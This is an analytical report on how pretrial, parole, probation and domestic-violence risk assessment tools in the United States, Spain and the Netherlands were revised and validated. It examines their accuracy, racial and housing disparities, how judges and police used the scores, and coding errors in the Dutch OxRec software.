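The new tool does not include sex as an item, and it does show differential prediction by sex. Among people with 9 to 11 points, the developers estimated that 65% of men and 54% of women would come to every hearing. Adjusting for this difference would have made some recommendations for women stricter, and the developers did not change the scores.

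The first results in use showed a smaller gap between Black and white people than projected. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) covers 25,300 cases from November 2019 to March 2020, in which the tool recommended release for 83.9% of Black people, 83.5% of white people and 85.8% of Hispanic people. The gap between Black and white people closed because the figure for white people fell further below its projection than the figure for Black people did. However, a bail reform law that took effect in January 2020 required police to give many people a court date without holding them. This changed the mix of people scored since 2014, so the tool itself may have done little to close the gap.

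The same eight items, points and cut points are still in use, according to the March 2026 guide from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency. Only the appearance rates printed next to the scores have changed.

| Score | Recommendation | People attending every hearing, 2020 report | People attending every hearing, 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Release | 93% | 96% |
| 19 to 24 | Release | 82% to 89% | 83% to 93% |
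| 16 to 18 | Release, but "consider all options" for violent felonies | 76% | 72% |
| 12 to 15 | Release for misdemeanours, "consider all options" for felonies | 71% | 62% |
| 0 to 11 | Release on recognizance not recommended | 42% to 63% | 30% to 48% |

The score now separates people more sharply than the developers expected. Someone charged with a misdemeanour who has 12 points still gets a recommendation for release, although 38 of every 100 people in that score range miss a hearing, up from 29. People with high scores now miss fewer hearings, so the same cut point does not necessarily lead to more missed hearings overall. If scores were spread as they were in 2014 and courts released everyone with 12 points or more, about 11 of every 100 people assessed would miss a hearing at the 2026 rates, compared with 12 at the earlier rates.

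### Colorado

The Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT) dates from 2012, and 25 of the state's 64 counties used it by October 2017. *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project* (Terranova and Ward, University of Northern Colorado, 2020) tested it on 3,386 assessments from seven counties in 2015 and 2016. The tool predicted a new arrest or missed hearing with an AUC of 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

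Changing the weights did not improve the tool's AUC. In the newer data, an earlier prison sentence should have counted for one point instead of ten, and an open case for two instead of 13. But the AUC was 0.59 with either set of weights, and also when every item counted for one point. A version with only six of the twelve items reached 0.60.

Terranova and Ward therefore looked for different items. In a survey, judges, lawyers and pretrial staff had complained that the CPAT ignored earlier missed hearings and relied too much on what defendants said about themselves. The researchers used machine learning to choose 11 items for a revised tool, the CPAT-R, which the seven counties tried from November 2018 to February 2019. They then dropped two items, one for any earlier arrest for violence and one for having lived less than a year at the current home.

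| Item | Most points in the CPAT (out of 82) | Most points in the recommended CPAT-R (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No phone | 5 | Dropped |
| Not owning or renting a home, not helping to pay for it | 13 | Dropped |
| Age at first arrest | 15 | 1 |
| Alcohol problem, past or current | 4 | 1, for a current alcohol or drug problem |
| Mental health treatment | 4 | Dropped |
| Earlier jail or prison sentence | 14 | Dropped |
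| On supervision, or had bond or supervision revoked | 9 | Dropped |
| Open case | 13 | 2 |
| Active warrant | 5 | 2 |
| Out of work and not studying | None | 2 |
| Two or more earlier arrests, any arrest in the past year | None | 6 |
| Any earlier missed hearing, one in the past year | None | 6 |

Age at first arrest, which a person can never change, fell from 18% to 5% of the maximum score. Arrests and missed hearings now make up 60%. A person who missed one hearing last year gets six points, because the missed hearing counts under two items.

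The pilot also shows how much a tool's apparent quality depends on the event it predicts. The table gives the AUCs for the same 1,486 released people.

| Event | CPAT | CPAT-R as piloted |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest or missed hearing | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Any new arrest | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| New arrest for violence | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Any missed hearing | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Missed hearing that led to a formal sanction, such as a warrant | 0.58 | 0.68 |

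Most of the improvement was in predicting missed hearings. Neither tool predicted violence reliably better than chance, and only 2.7% of released people in the pilot had a new violent charge. A high CPAT-R score is therefore mostly a forecast of missed hearings, even if a judge reads it as a sign of danger. The researchers kept the combined event, although they could have predicted only the missed hearings that courts treated as serious, which the CPAT-R forecast best.

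### Did dropping two items make the CPAT-R fairer?

In the sample used to adjust the CPAT-R, 30% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants had a new arrest or missed a hearing. Better items could therefore have reduced a racial gap more here than in New York, where the recorded outcomes differed by race. But each time Terranova and Ward removed an item, they also chose a new cut point between low and high risk.

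| Version of the CPAT-R | Cut point | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As piloted | 12 | 24% | 37% | 29% |
| Without earlier violent arrest | 9 | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| Without earlier violent arrest or time at home | 11 | 26% | 34% | 31% |
| Without earlier violent arrest or any earlier missed hearing | 10 | 17% | 21% | 22% |

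The table can't show how much of any change in false positive rates came from dropping the violence item, because the cut point changed too. Dropping the item appears to remove the racial gap, but the cut point also fell from 12 to 9. The item was worth one point, and removing it could only lower a person's score, so at the same cut point the false positive rate could not have risen for any group. The rate for white defendants rose from 24% to 33% because the cut point was lower. When the cut point went back up to 11 in the next version, Black defendants again had the higher rate, by eight percentage points.

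The same problem affects the result for homeless people, though here the item was clearly flawed. Among people who had no new arrest or missed hearing, 97% of homeless people and 22% of housed people got the point for having lived at their current home for less than a year. After the researchers dropped the item and raised the cut point from 9 to 11, the false positive rate fell from 60% to 46% for homeless people and from 31% to 26% for housed people.

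A large gap remained, and the work item helps explain why. Among people with no new arrest or missed hearing, 74% of homeless people were out of work, compared with 34% of housed people. The researchers tried removing this item too, which cut the false positive rates to 32% for homeless people and 21% for housed people. But the tool then missed 63% of the housed people who were arrested or missed a hearing, so the researchers kept the item.

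### The ACLU's objections

In an October 2020 letter, the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, urged the state's judges and lawyers not to adopt the CPAT-R and to stop using risk assessment tools altogether. Four months later, the chief judge of the district that covers Mesa County cited the letter when cancelling the local bond guidelines, which relied partly on the CPAT. *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)* (Flynn, 2021) repeats the ACLU's claims without testing them, but the study's own tables support some of them.

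The ACLU argued that the CPAT is biased against Black and homeless people. These are the study's figures for everyone released in the pilot:

| | Black | White | Homeless | Housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest or missed hearing | 33% | 35% | 48% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 53% | 79% | 51% |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 42% | 49% | 38% |

The claim about race holds up because the base rates are nearly equal, so they cannot explain why the CPAT flagged so many more of the Black defendants who went on to have no new arrest or missed hearing. The positive predictive value also supports the claim.

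The claim about homelessness is only partly right, because the ACLU misread the table. According to the letter that Flynn attached, 79% of homeless people in the highest risk category had no new arrest or missed hearing, compared with 51% of housed people. Those numbers are actually false positive rates, meaning that the CPAT flagged 79% of the homeless people who had no new arrest or missed hearing, and 51% of the housed people who had none. Among people the tool flagged, 51% of homeless people and 62% of housed people had no new arrest or missed hearing, so a flag was wrong less often for homeless people.

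The ACLU also warned that the CPAT-R may be more biased than the CPAT, because it wrongly flagged Black people 1.5 times as often as white people. That ratio comes from the piloted version (37% against 24%). The recommended version had a ratio of 1.3 in the same sample, and in a separate test sample of 500 people its false positive rate was lower for Black people (13%) than for white people (19%). This is weak evidence of fairness, because the 13% represents only about seven people. The test results for homeless people support the ACLU, since the recommended version wrongly flagged 36% of them and 15% of housed people.

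According to the letter, earlier missed hearings are the item most likely to cause the racial gap. Among people with no new arrest or missed hearing, 78% of Black defendants and 55% of white defendants had missed a hearing before. Dropping both this item and the violence item reduced the racial gap to four points, but the tool then failed to flag 75% of the Black defendants and 64% of the white defendants who were arrested or missed a hearing.

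The ACLU's most striking comparison is its least sound, because the two tools were tested on different people and the outcomes were recorded differently. The ACLU concludes that the new tool, the CPAT-R, is worse at identifying high-risk people because 74% of those in its top category had no new arrest, compared with 58% in the CPAT's. The CPAT figure comes from the sample used to build that tool in 2012. The CPAT-R figure comes from the pilot six years later, when the researchers counted new charges filed in court.

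The share of people who came to every hearing was 91% in CPAT-R category 1, 71% in category 2, 67% in category 3 and 66% in category 4. A judge who learns that a defendant is in category 4 rather than category 3 therefore knows almost nothing more about whether that person will come to court.

### Minnesota

Minnesota's courts based their statewide tool, the Minnesota Pretrial Assessment Tool (MNPAT), on one from Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis. Only Hennepin had tested it when other counties began using the MNPAT in December 2018, and Hennepin opted out of the statewide version. As a result, 82 counties were using a tool that had not been tested there.

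*Minnesota Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (Medhanie, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2023) tested the MNPAT on 6,198 cases. The tool rated 44% of these defendants as higher risk, but only 30% missed a hearing or were convicted of a new crime committed before their case ended. It predicted these events to some extent overall, but its predictive power was negligible for Black and Native American defendants.

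The old tool gave up to 12 points for the current charge, up to nine for earlier warrants and up to nine for each past conviction, with no upper limit. It also scored work, drug or alcohol use, homelessness and age at first conviction. The researchers tried different combinations of items and checked whether each item had the same relationship with the outcome in every racial group. A committee of judges, lawyers and corrections officials chose a version with three items:

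| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Working or studying less than 20 hours a week, with no public income assistance | 6 |
| Another case pending | 8 |
| Already on probation, pretrial release or other supervision | 4 |

Medhanie and colleagues found that this version predicted better than the old one and showed no significant racial or gender differences in prediction. They define bias as a difference in AUC between groups, the measure that had not detected PATTERN's racial differences. Their statistical plan for the old tool also included a test of whether people with the same score failed at different rates, which would reveal such differences.

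The new tool is unusually easy to read because each total comes from only one combination of items. A judge who sees a score of 10 knows that the person is unemployed and under supervision but has no other pending case. The committee also replaced the labels "lower", "moderate" and "higher" with a range for the percentage of people with that score who attend every hearing and commit no new crime.

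The drawback is that work now counts for a third of the maximum score. Someone who has lost a job gets six points even with no other case and no supervision, while someone with a job and ten old convictions can get none. New York removed work from its tool, Colorado added it and Minnesota doubled its points. These different choices are less surprising given that work, housing and phones all partly reflect poverty, so if one is dropped, another can still provide much of the same information.

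## Does correcting the score correct the decisions made with it?

The revisions in New York, Colorado and Minnesota changed what a tool measures or how it adds up the answers. But even an accurate score can lead to bad decisions if the decision framework assigns the wrong response to it or the people using it have a different aim.

### One set of scores and many local rules

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures, gives a judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a raised risk of an arrest for violence. Its nine items cover age, criminal history and the current charge, but not race or sex.

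Because the tool scores missed hearings and new arrests separately, a court could respond to each risk differently, for example by sending reminders to people likely to miss a hearing. Early users instead combined the scores in a Decision Making Framework, a local table that produced a single recommendation. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* includes a table that puts everyone with the top score for missed hearings at risk level 5, whatever their score for new arrests. Someone with only a 3 for missed hearings can reach the same level through a high score for new arrests. A judge who looks only at the level cannot tell which score put a person there.

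In 2018 Arnold Ventures replaced this framework with a Release Conditions Matrix, which matches the scores to levels of supervision and support. In 2021 Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that advises the tool's users, urged places with old frameworks to switch. Its guidance, *Responsible Use of the PSA*, asks for these changes:

| Practice in older frameworks | Advice |
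|---|---|
| Recommending detention for some scores | Use the table only after a judge has decided to release the person |
| Recommending money bail | Leave money bail out |
| Raising the level automatically for serious charges | Let the judge consider the charge case by case |
| Colouring high scores orange or red | Avoid these colours, because they can cause needless alarm |

All four changes alter the table and leave the items and their weights as they were. Ending automatic increases would have removed the San Francisco rule that let police influence a recommendation through the charges they chose. But APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* explains that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge gets a very low PSA score, so the matrix alone would suggest few conditions or none. Many places therefore add separate guidance about such charges, so the charge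 can still affect the decision.

The guide also cites research finding that people in places with a matrix came to court more often and had fewer new offences than people elsewhere. Places that adopt a matrix may differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the matrix helped. Studies of what judges did with scores and recommendations provide better evidence.

### Kentucky judges and a new recommendation

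In June 2011, Kentucky began giving judges who set bail a recommendation along with the risk score, which stayed the same. Judges had previously received each defendant's predicted risk without a recommendation. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, they now also received a recommendation not to set money bail. They received no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how decisions changed in the two sets of cases. Suppose the share of defendants who get bail without a money condition rises from 25% to 40% in lower-risk cases and from 10% to 12% in high-risk cases. The 2-point rise in high-risk cases might reflect a general trend, so it is subtracted from the 15-point rise in lower-risk cases, which leaves an estimated effect of 13 points for the recommendation. The actual estimates were between 10 and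 15 points, an increase of about 50%. Comparing people just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk gave a similar relative increase.

The judges had no new predictions, so better information cannot explain the change. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed their decisions because a judge who followed it could share the blame with the legislature that introduced it if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because judges may simply have done what the legislature asked.

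The effect on detention was much smaller. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) followed Kentucky's decisions over a longer period and found that the 2011 reform changed bail practice considerably but raised the number of people released only slightly. Some defendants would have paid money bail anyway, so dropping the money condition did not change whether they went home. The changes also faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime rose somewhat.

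The recommendation also widened a racial gap. Among people with the same score, Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less. A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants and raises the share of defendants without money bail from 30% to 50%. Another sees 50 of each and raises it from 30% to 35%. Across both judges, the share rises from 30% for both groups to 44% for white defendants and 39% for Black defendants.

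### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a stronger test of the PSA. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received the PSA scores, the framework's recommendation and the facts behind them only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not influence the number, so the even- and odd-numbered cases were comparable.

The framework recommended either a signature bond, under which a defendant goes free on a promise to return, or cash bail. The first results, from Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, cover 1,891 people over 12 months of follow-up and suggest that the PSA made almost no difference. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later compared each decision with the recommendation, including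 the recommendations that the judge never saw. Together, the two sets of figures show what happened:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail when the framework recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the framework recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Signature bonds in total | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
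| Missed a hearing | 29% | 30% |
| Recorded new crime | 28% | 27% |
| Recorded new violent crime | 5% | 6% |

The judge did respond to the tool, disagreeing with its recommendation in 24% of cases, down from 30%. But the judge became stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and these changes cancelled out in the total.

These changes could still have been useful if the judge had become better at choosing whom to release. Because of the selective labels problem, Ben-Michael and colleagues cannot count all the unnecessary uses of cash bail, but they can measure the difference between the groups. Assignment was random, so about the same share of each group would have come to court if released on a signature bond. If the judge gave signature bonds to more of the people who would have come to court in one group, fewer of them must have received cash bail.

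Without the PSA, 51.6% of all defendants received a signature bond and came to court, and 23.1% received one and missed a hearing. With the PSA, the figures were 51.1% and 23.3%. Unnecessary cash bail therefore rose by about 0.6 points and mistaken releases by 0.2, so the judge's error rate for missed hearings was about 0.8 points higher with the PSA, but in a sample this small that is no evidence of a difference.

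The judge's discretion protected some defendants from a framework that was too harsh. The framework recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge acting alone imposed it on 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendations in every case would have produced significantly more errors for missed hearings and violent crime than the judge did, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no problem.

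The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), showed the same pattern. Court commissioners, who hold these hearings, moved modestly towards the recommendations. Of people with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA and 58% when the commissioner did not. But cases with and without the PSA did not differ significantly in missed hearings, new crimes, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

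Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. People with high scores for missed hearings did not miss many more of them than people with low scores, so the PSA may have been poor at sorting people by risk in this county. Cash bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that share applies to people with a score of 5, and the PSA moved 13% of them from a signature bond to cash bail, new crime would be expected to fall by only about 0.65 percentage points (0.13 × 0.05). Even a much better score would therefore have had little effect through bail decisions.

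The trial tested both the score and a framework that recommended money bail, which the tool's backers had advised against since 2018. Its result therefore can't be attributed only to judges failing to use a good score. A framework that led to reminders or transport might have had a different result, but the trial cannot show whether it would.

The county extended the tool before the findings were in. According to a timeline by the research organisation MDRC (2023), judicial officers received the PSA and the framework's recommendation in all assessed cases from January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes the tool as still in use. The council heard the final results in January 2024, but its review mentions no change to the scores or the framework. It does report that the county changed the timing of first hearings so that defendants could see a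 court official sooner.

### New York judges and felony charges

New York City provides a better test of what judges do with an informative score. Its revised tool had an AUC of 0.796 for people who came before judges in 2022 and 2023, up from 0.677 in the 2014 sample. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions at 251,917 first hearings from 2021 to 2023.

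| Most serious charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judge agreed with a recommendation for release | Judge agreed with a recommendation against release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges nearly always followed the tool's recommendations for caution but followed its recommendations for release much less often. When the tool recommended release for someone charged with a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of cases and ordered supervised release in about 29%.

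Judges' decisions on particular charges suggest that they were responding to danger, whereas the tool predicts only whether someone will come to court. New York law does not let judges set bail on the grounds that someone is dangerous. Judges followed 48% of release recommendations in violent felony cases involving assault, but only 11% in those involving firearms or other weapons. Yet Goh and colleagues cite research showing that people charged with felony weapons offences are more likely than others to come to court.

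Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score already includes. This criticism is less clear-cut under the law, which requires judges to consider many factors. Amendments in 2022 extended several of these to all cases, including a history of using or possessing firearms and whether the current charge involves serious harm. The attendance figures are also inconclusive, because judges chose whom to release. Of people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 92% came to every hearing, but the people judges held might have done worse.

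The racial gap also came mostly from judges' decisions. The tool recommended release for 78% of Black people and 77% of white people charged with violent felonies. Among those it recommended for release, judges released 26% of Black people on recognizance and set bail for 44%. The figures were 32% and 39% for Hispanic people, and 43% and 29% for white people. After adjustment for other recorded differences between the cases, Black people were still nine percentage points less likely than white people to be released on recognizance and six points more likely to face bail. Facts missing from the data, such as details of the alleged offence, could explain some of the remaining gap.

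How often judges followed the tool also varied by borough. For non-violent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed 39% to 43%. So even if the tool's recommendations were uniform, a defendant's chance of release still depended partly on where the hearing was held.

Judges' agreement with the tool has also fallen over time, although the tool stayed the same. In violent felony cases, their decisions matched 44% of release recommendations in early 2020, before the pandemic, 33% in the last quarter of that year and 30% in 2023. The study cannot show how often judges looked at the recommendation, so some may have agreed or disagreed with it without seeing it. Either way, the much more lenient cut points that the city adopted in 2019 did not lead judges to routinely release people charged with felonies.

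### Police officers and VioGén in Spain

Spanish police rarely change the risk level their software assigns. Since 2007, they have used a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner will suffer more of it. Officers answer questions such as whether the man used a weapon, and the software assigns a risk level, which largely determines the protection she gets. At the lowest levels, officers check on her discreetly from time to time. At the highest, they give her an alarm button and monitor the man's movements.

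Officers can raise the level by hand if they think the danger is greater. According to the best-known figure, they keep the computed level in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study, and Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, repeats it. Spanish officials also gave New York Times reporters a figure of about 95%, as reported in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024).

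Officers may agree with the software at a high rate because they defer to it, or because they reached the same view themselves. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives two reasons to suspect deference. The computed level becomes an anchor, a first value that shapes how an officer interprets everything else. It also comes with a ready-made set of protective measures, so an officer with a heavy workload has little reason to redo the assessment.

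This matters because women rated at the lower levels are still at risk. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women at the "negligible" level and 14% at the "low" level reported further harm. At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. The reporters found that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low. Sanz Gallardo mistakenly gives this figure as 55 of 247.

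The score seems to have some predictive value, even though 55 of the 98 killings in the review were of women rated in the lower levels. About 85% of the women with active cases in November 2024 had these ratings, which indicate little risk. If the share was similar in the years of the killings, a score with no predictive value would have put about 83 of the 98 women in the lower levels. On the same assumption, women with higher ratings were killed at more than four times the rate of the others, even though police gave them more protection. But most of the women killed still had lower ratings, because so many women are rated in those levels. A rule that gives these women little protection will miss many deaths even if the score ranks risk fairly well.

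The government announced an overhaul in January 2025 and described it as a long-planned update. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. A summary by the trade union CCOO lists the remaining four levels as low, medium, high and extreme. Police must also enter more information, and some women receive a personal protection plan.

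Spain's Ministry of the Interior set out the new police protocol in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which replaces six earlier sets of instructions. The protocol adds procedures for cases that may turn lethal, with alerts to judges and prosecutors, and for men who have abused several women or the same woman repeatedly. The software had been running since October 2024, and the protocol took effect in the summer of 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy.

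The overhaul therefore changed both the information that police enter and the response to it. Removing the lowest level resembles changing the federal prison tool's cut points, because it can change how police treat a woman without improving the ranking. It will probably have more effect than a similar change would in New York, since Spanish officers usually keep the level the tool assigns. It is harder to tell whether officers now question the level more often, or whether fewer women suffer repeat violence. Sanz Gallardo describes the reform as an attempt to restore human judgement but still relies on the old 95% figure and gives no results for the new version.

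### When the permitted use changes

Two American agencies changed how staff could use a risk score without claiming that the score predicted anything new. One was US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment when it arrests people for immigration violations. Their detention is civil, so it is not supposed to be a punishment. The tool rates the risk that a person will flee or endanger the public, and it could once recommend release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed that recommendation in 2017.

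In New York, the local ICE office released about 47% of people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% from then until September 2019, according to the plaintiffs' figures in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action against the office. In 2020 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the office's practice of detaining nearly everyone. The tool's new output may not have caused the whole drop, because the government had also adopted a much stricter policy on immigration detention in 2017. Officers could still release people, but the agency no longer wanted them to and had removed the recommendation that would have supported release.

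Louisiana went further by making a risk score a legal requirement for seeking parole. Under a law that took effect in August 2024, only prisoners rated low risk by the state's TIGER tool (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) can seek parole. The tool was meant to help prison staff choose suitable classes and treatment. In 2025, ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News reported that Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old, lost his chance of a parole hearing because the tool rated him moderate risk. The tool relies heavily on facts about a person's past, such as age at first arrest, which prisoners cannot change by taking classes.

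The same error does much more harm under the new use. If TIGER overestimates the risk of someone who needs no help, its original use might send that person to an unnecessary class, but the new law bars them from asking the parole board for release. Revalidation would not reveal this problem, because a legislature can give a score a new use without changing the scores or the recorded outcomes.

Louisiana's change had the most certain effect on decisions because it left the parole board no discretion. Where officials could still choose, the result depended on whether the new recommendation suited their aims and who would be blamed for a mistake. Kentucky's legislature persuaded judges to set money bail less often, at least for a time, but this led to few extra releases. Dane County's commissioners changed some decisions without changing the outcomes, and New York's judges rejected most release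 recommendations in violent felony cases. An agency that corrects a score also needs to record whether staff saw the recommendation, what they decided, and why they departed from it if they did. Without those records, it cannot tell whether a failure came from the prediction, the framework or the people using them.

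## Why did flawed tools stay in use for years in the Netherlands and Catalonia?

Two European agencies used risk assessment tools for years before anyone showed how badly they worked. From 2018 the Dutch probation service ran OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) with two of its formulas swapped. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009, and among people released in 2019 it missed 84% of those who later returned to prison. The Dutch errors were mostly in the software, so inspectors could find them by reading the code. Researchers could find RisCanvi's errors only from reliable records of who had returned to prison, which take at least five years to complete.

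### Errors in the OxRec software

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether someone should have treatment or stay away from a certain place. For each advisory report, they enter 13 facts about the person into OxRec, which estimates the chance of any new offence, and of a new violent one, within one and two years. For any new offence, a chance below 30% counts as low risk and one above 50% as high. The probation service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report published by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) on 12 February 2026.

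The inspectors compared the service's code with the formula that OxRec's developers had published. They found three errors, all present since 2018:

- The code used the prisoners' formula for people who had not been in prison, and the other formula for prisoners. Scores were therefore too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. The swap happened to cancel this error, because it gave them the prisoners' formula after all.
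- In the estimate for any new offence, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so scores were too low for people with a drug problem.

The error in the weight for drug misuse was small. In the type of model OxRec uses, a weight w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w, so drug misuse multiplied the rate by 1.67 instead of 1.77. Someone whose correct two-year risk was 51% would have received about 49%, which is still enough to move them from high to medium risk.

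Because of the second error, people with short spells in detention start to get the wrong formula if programmers undo only the swap. The government's letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), reports that the service undid the swap in autumn 2025. It mentions a few software changes but specifies only this one.

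The service had also left out two of the original tool's items. It dropped migration background to avoid discrimination and gave everyone 30.75% of that item's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners used to build the tool had such a background. This keeps the average score about right in a population like the Swedish one, but compared with the original formula, it lowers the scores of people with a migration background and raises everyone else's. The other missing item was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch test data did not include it, so the software scores everyone as if they had no such illness, and staff cannot enter one even when they know about it. People with psychosis therefore get scores that are too low.

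To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the service's version and the version the developers intended.

| Category in the service's version | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For any new offence, the estimate was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points.

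These are shares of possible answer combinations, each counted once however rare it is, not shares of real people. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), nevertheless describes the errors as affecting about a quarter of recommendations. Three of the four possible answers about time in detention are six months or longer, so most of the combinations probably describe long-term prisoners, whose scores the swap lowered. But the service also assesses many people who are not in prison, and the swap raised their scores. Real scores may therefore have been too high more often than the simulation suggests.

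Part of the 21% of wrong categories comes from leaving out migration background and severe mental illness, which the inspectors' benchmark included. But in its letter, the government attributes the whole 21% to the software errors. The benchmark also shows only what the developers intended, so a score that matched it could still be wrong about Dutch offenders.

### A formula from Swedish prisons

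OxRec's weights are based on data from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applied the weights to prisoners, but also to people on probation and unconvicted suspects.

Before the service adopted the tool, its developers tested it on Dutch records of 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 on probation in 2011 and 2012. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports that the AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands, and that the tool greatly overestimated how many people would reoffend. The developers then recalibrated it, which lowered everyone's predicted risk in the same way.

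This kind of correction can fix the average estimate without improving the ranking. Suppose the tool estimates one person's risk at 60% and another's at 40%, and the developers multiply both by 0.75. The new estimates are 45% and 30%, so the first person still ranks above the second. If being out of work raises the risk less in the Netherlands than in Sweden, the tool will still rank unemployed people too high after the developers lower the average.

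The service also changed what the items meant. In the Swedish data, a person counted as working if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff also count volunteering and looking after children as work. The definitions differ for 11 of the 13 items, and the weights depend on those definitions.

Refitting the weights to Dutch data would have corrected for both the new definitions and the missing items. According to the inspectorate, the service could have done this during the test before adoption, or later with the data it had collected since 2018. But refitting could have made another problem worse. Items correlated with migration background, such as neighbourhood, could have taken over some of its weight, as with the deleted work item in the invented county.

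### The warning about neighbourhood and income

OxRec uses a person's postcode to look up a neighbourhood score based on social and economic statistics. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in a Dutch legal journal that this score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. The tool could then lead to ethnic profiling even without asking about ethnicity.

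The probation service replied that the Dutch version contained no ethnic items. The minister for legal protection, Sander Dekker, gave parliament a similar answer, recorded in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Van Nispen and Dekker, 2020). He said the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by race, ethnicity, religion or origin, and that it made the estimate more reliable. This did not address Van Dijck's point that an item can measure poverty and still put one ethnic group at a disadvantage.

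The developers gave a fuller defence in *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe, 2022), where they argued that the neighbourhood item has very little influence. Each step up their ten-band scale of neighbourhood deprivation multiplies the rate of reoffending by only 1.03, compared with 1.5 for a drug use disorder. Adjusting for immigrant status in the Swedish data did not change this figure, which suggests that the item was not simply a proxy for immigration. They also pointed out that removing a tool leaves human judgement, which may be more biased and is harder to inspect.

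The nine steps from the least to the most deprived band compound to a factor of about 1.3 (1.03⁹). Someone with a 9% chance of a new violent offence in the least deprived band would have about a 12% chance in the most deprived one. The cutoff between low and medium risk of violence is 10%, so the address alone could move that person from low to medium risk.

Fazel and colleagues also relied on calibration. They saw no systematic overestimation in the Dutch samples, and they reasoned that an error affecting ethnic minorities would show up in the overall results because minorities make up a large part of the sample. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the tool gives 1,000 people a 30% risk. If 231 of the 700 people without a migration background reoffend (33%) and 69 of the 300 with one do (23%), the total is 300, and the tool looks perfectly calibrated overall. The developers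 acknowledged that only a test by subgroup could show whether such an error existed, but nobody had done one by the time of the inspection.

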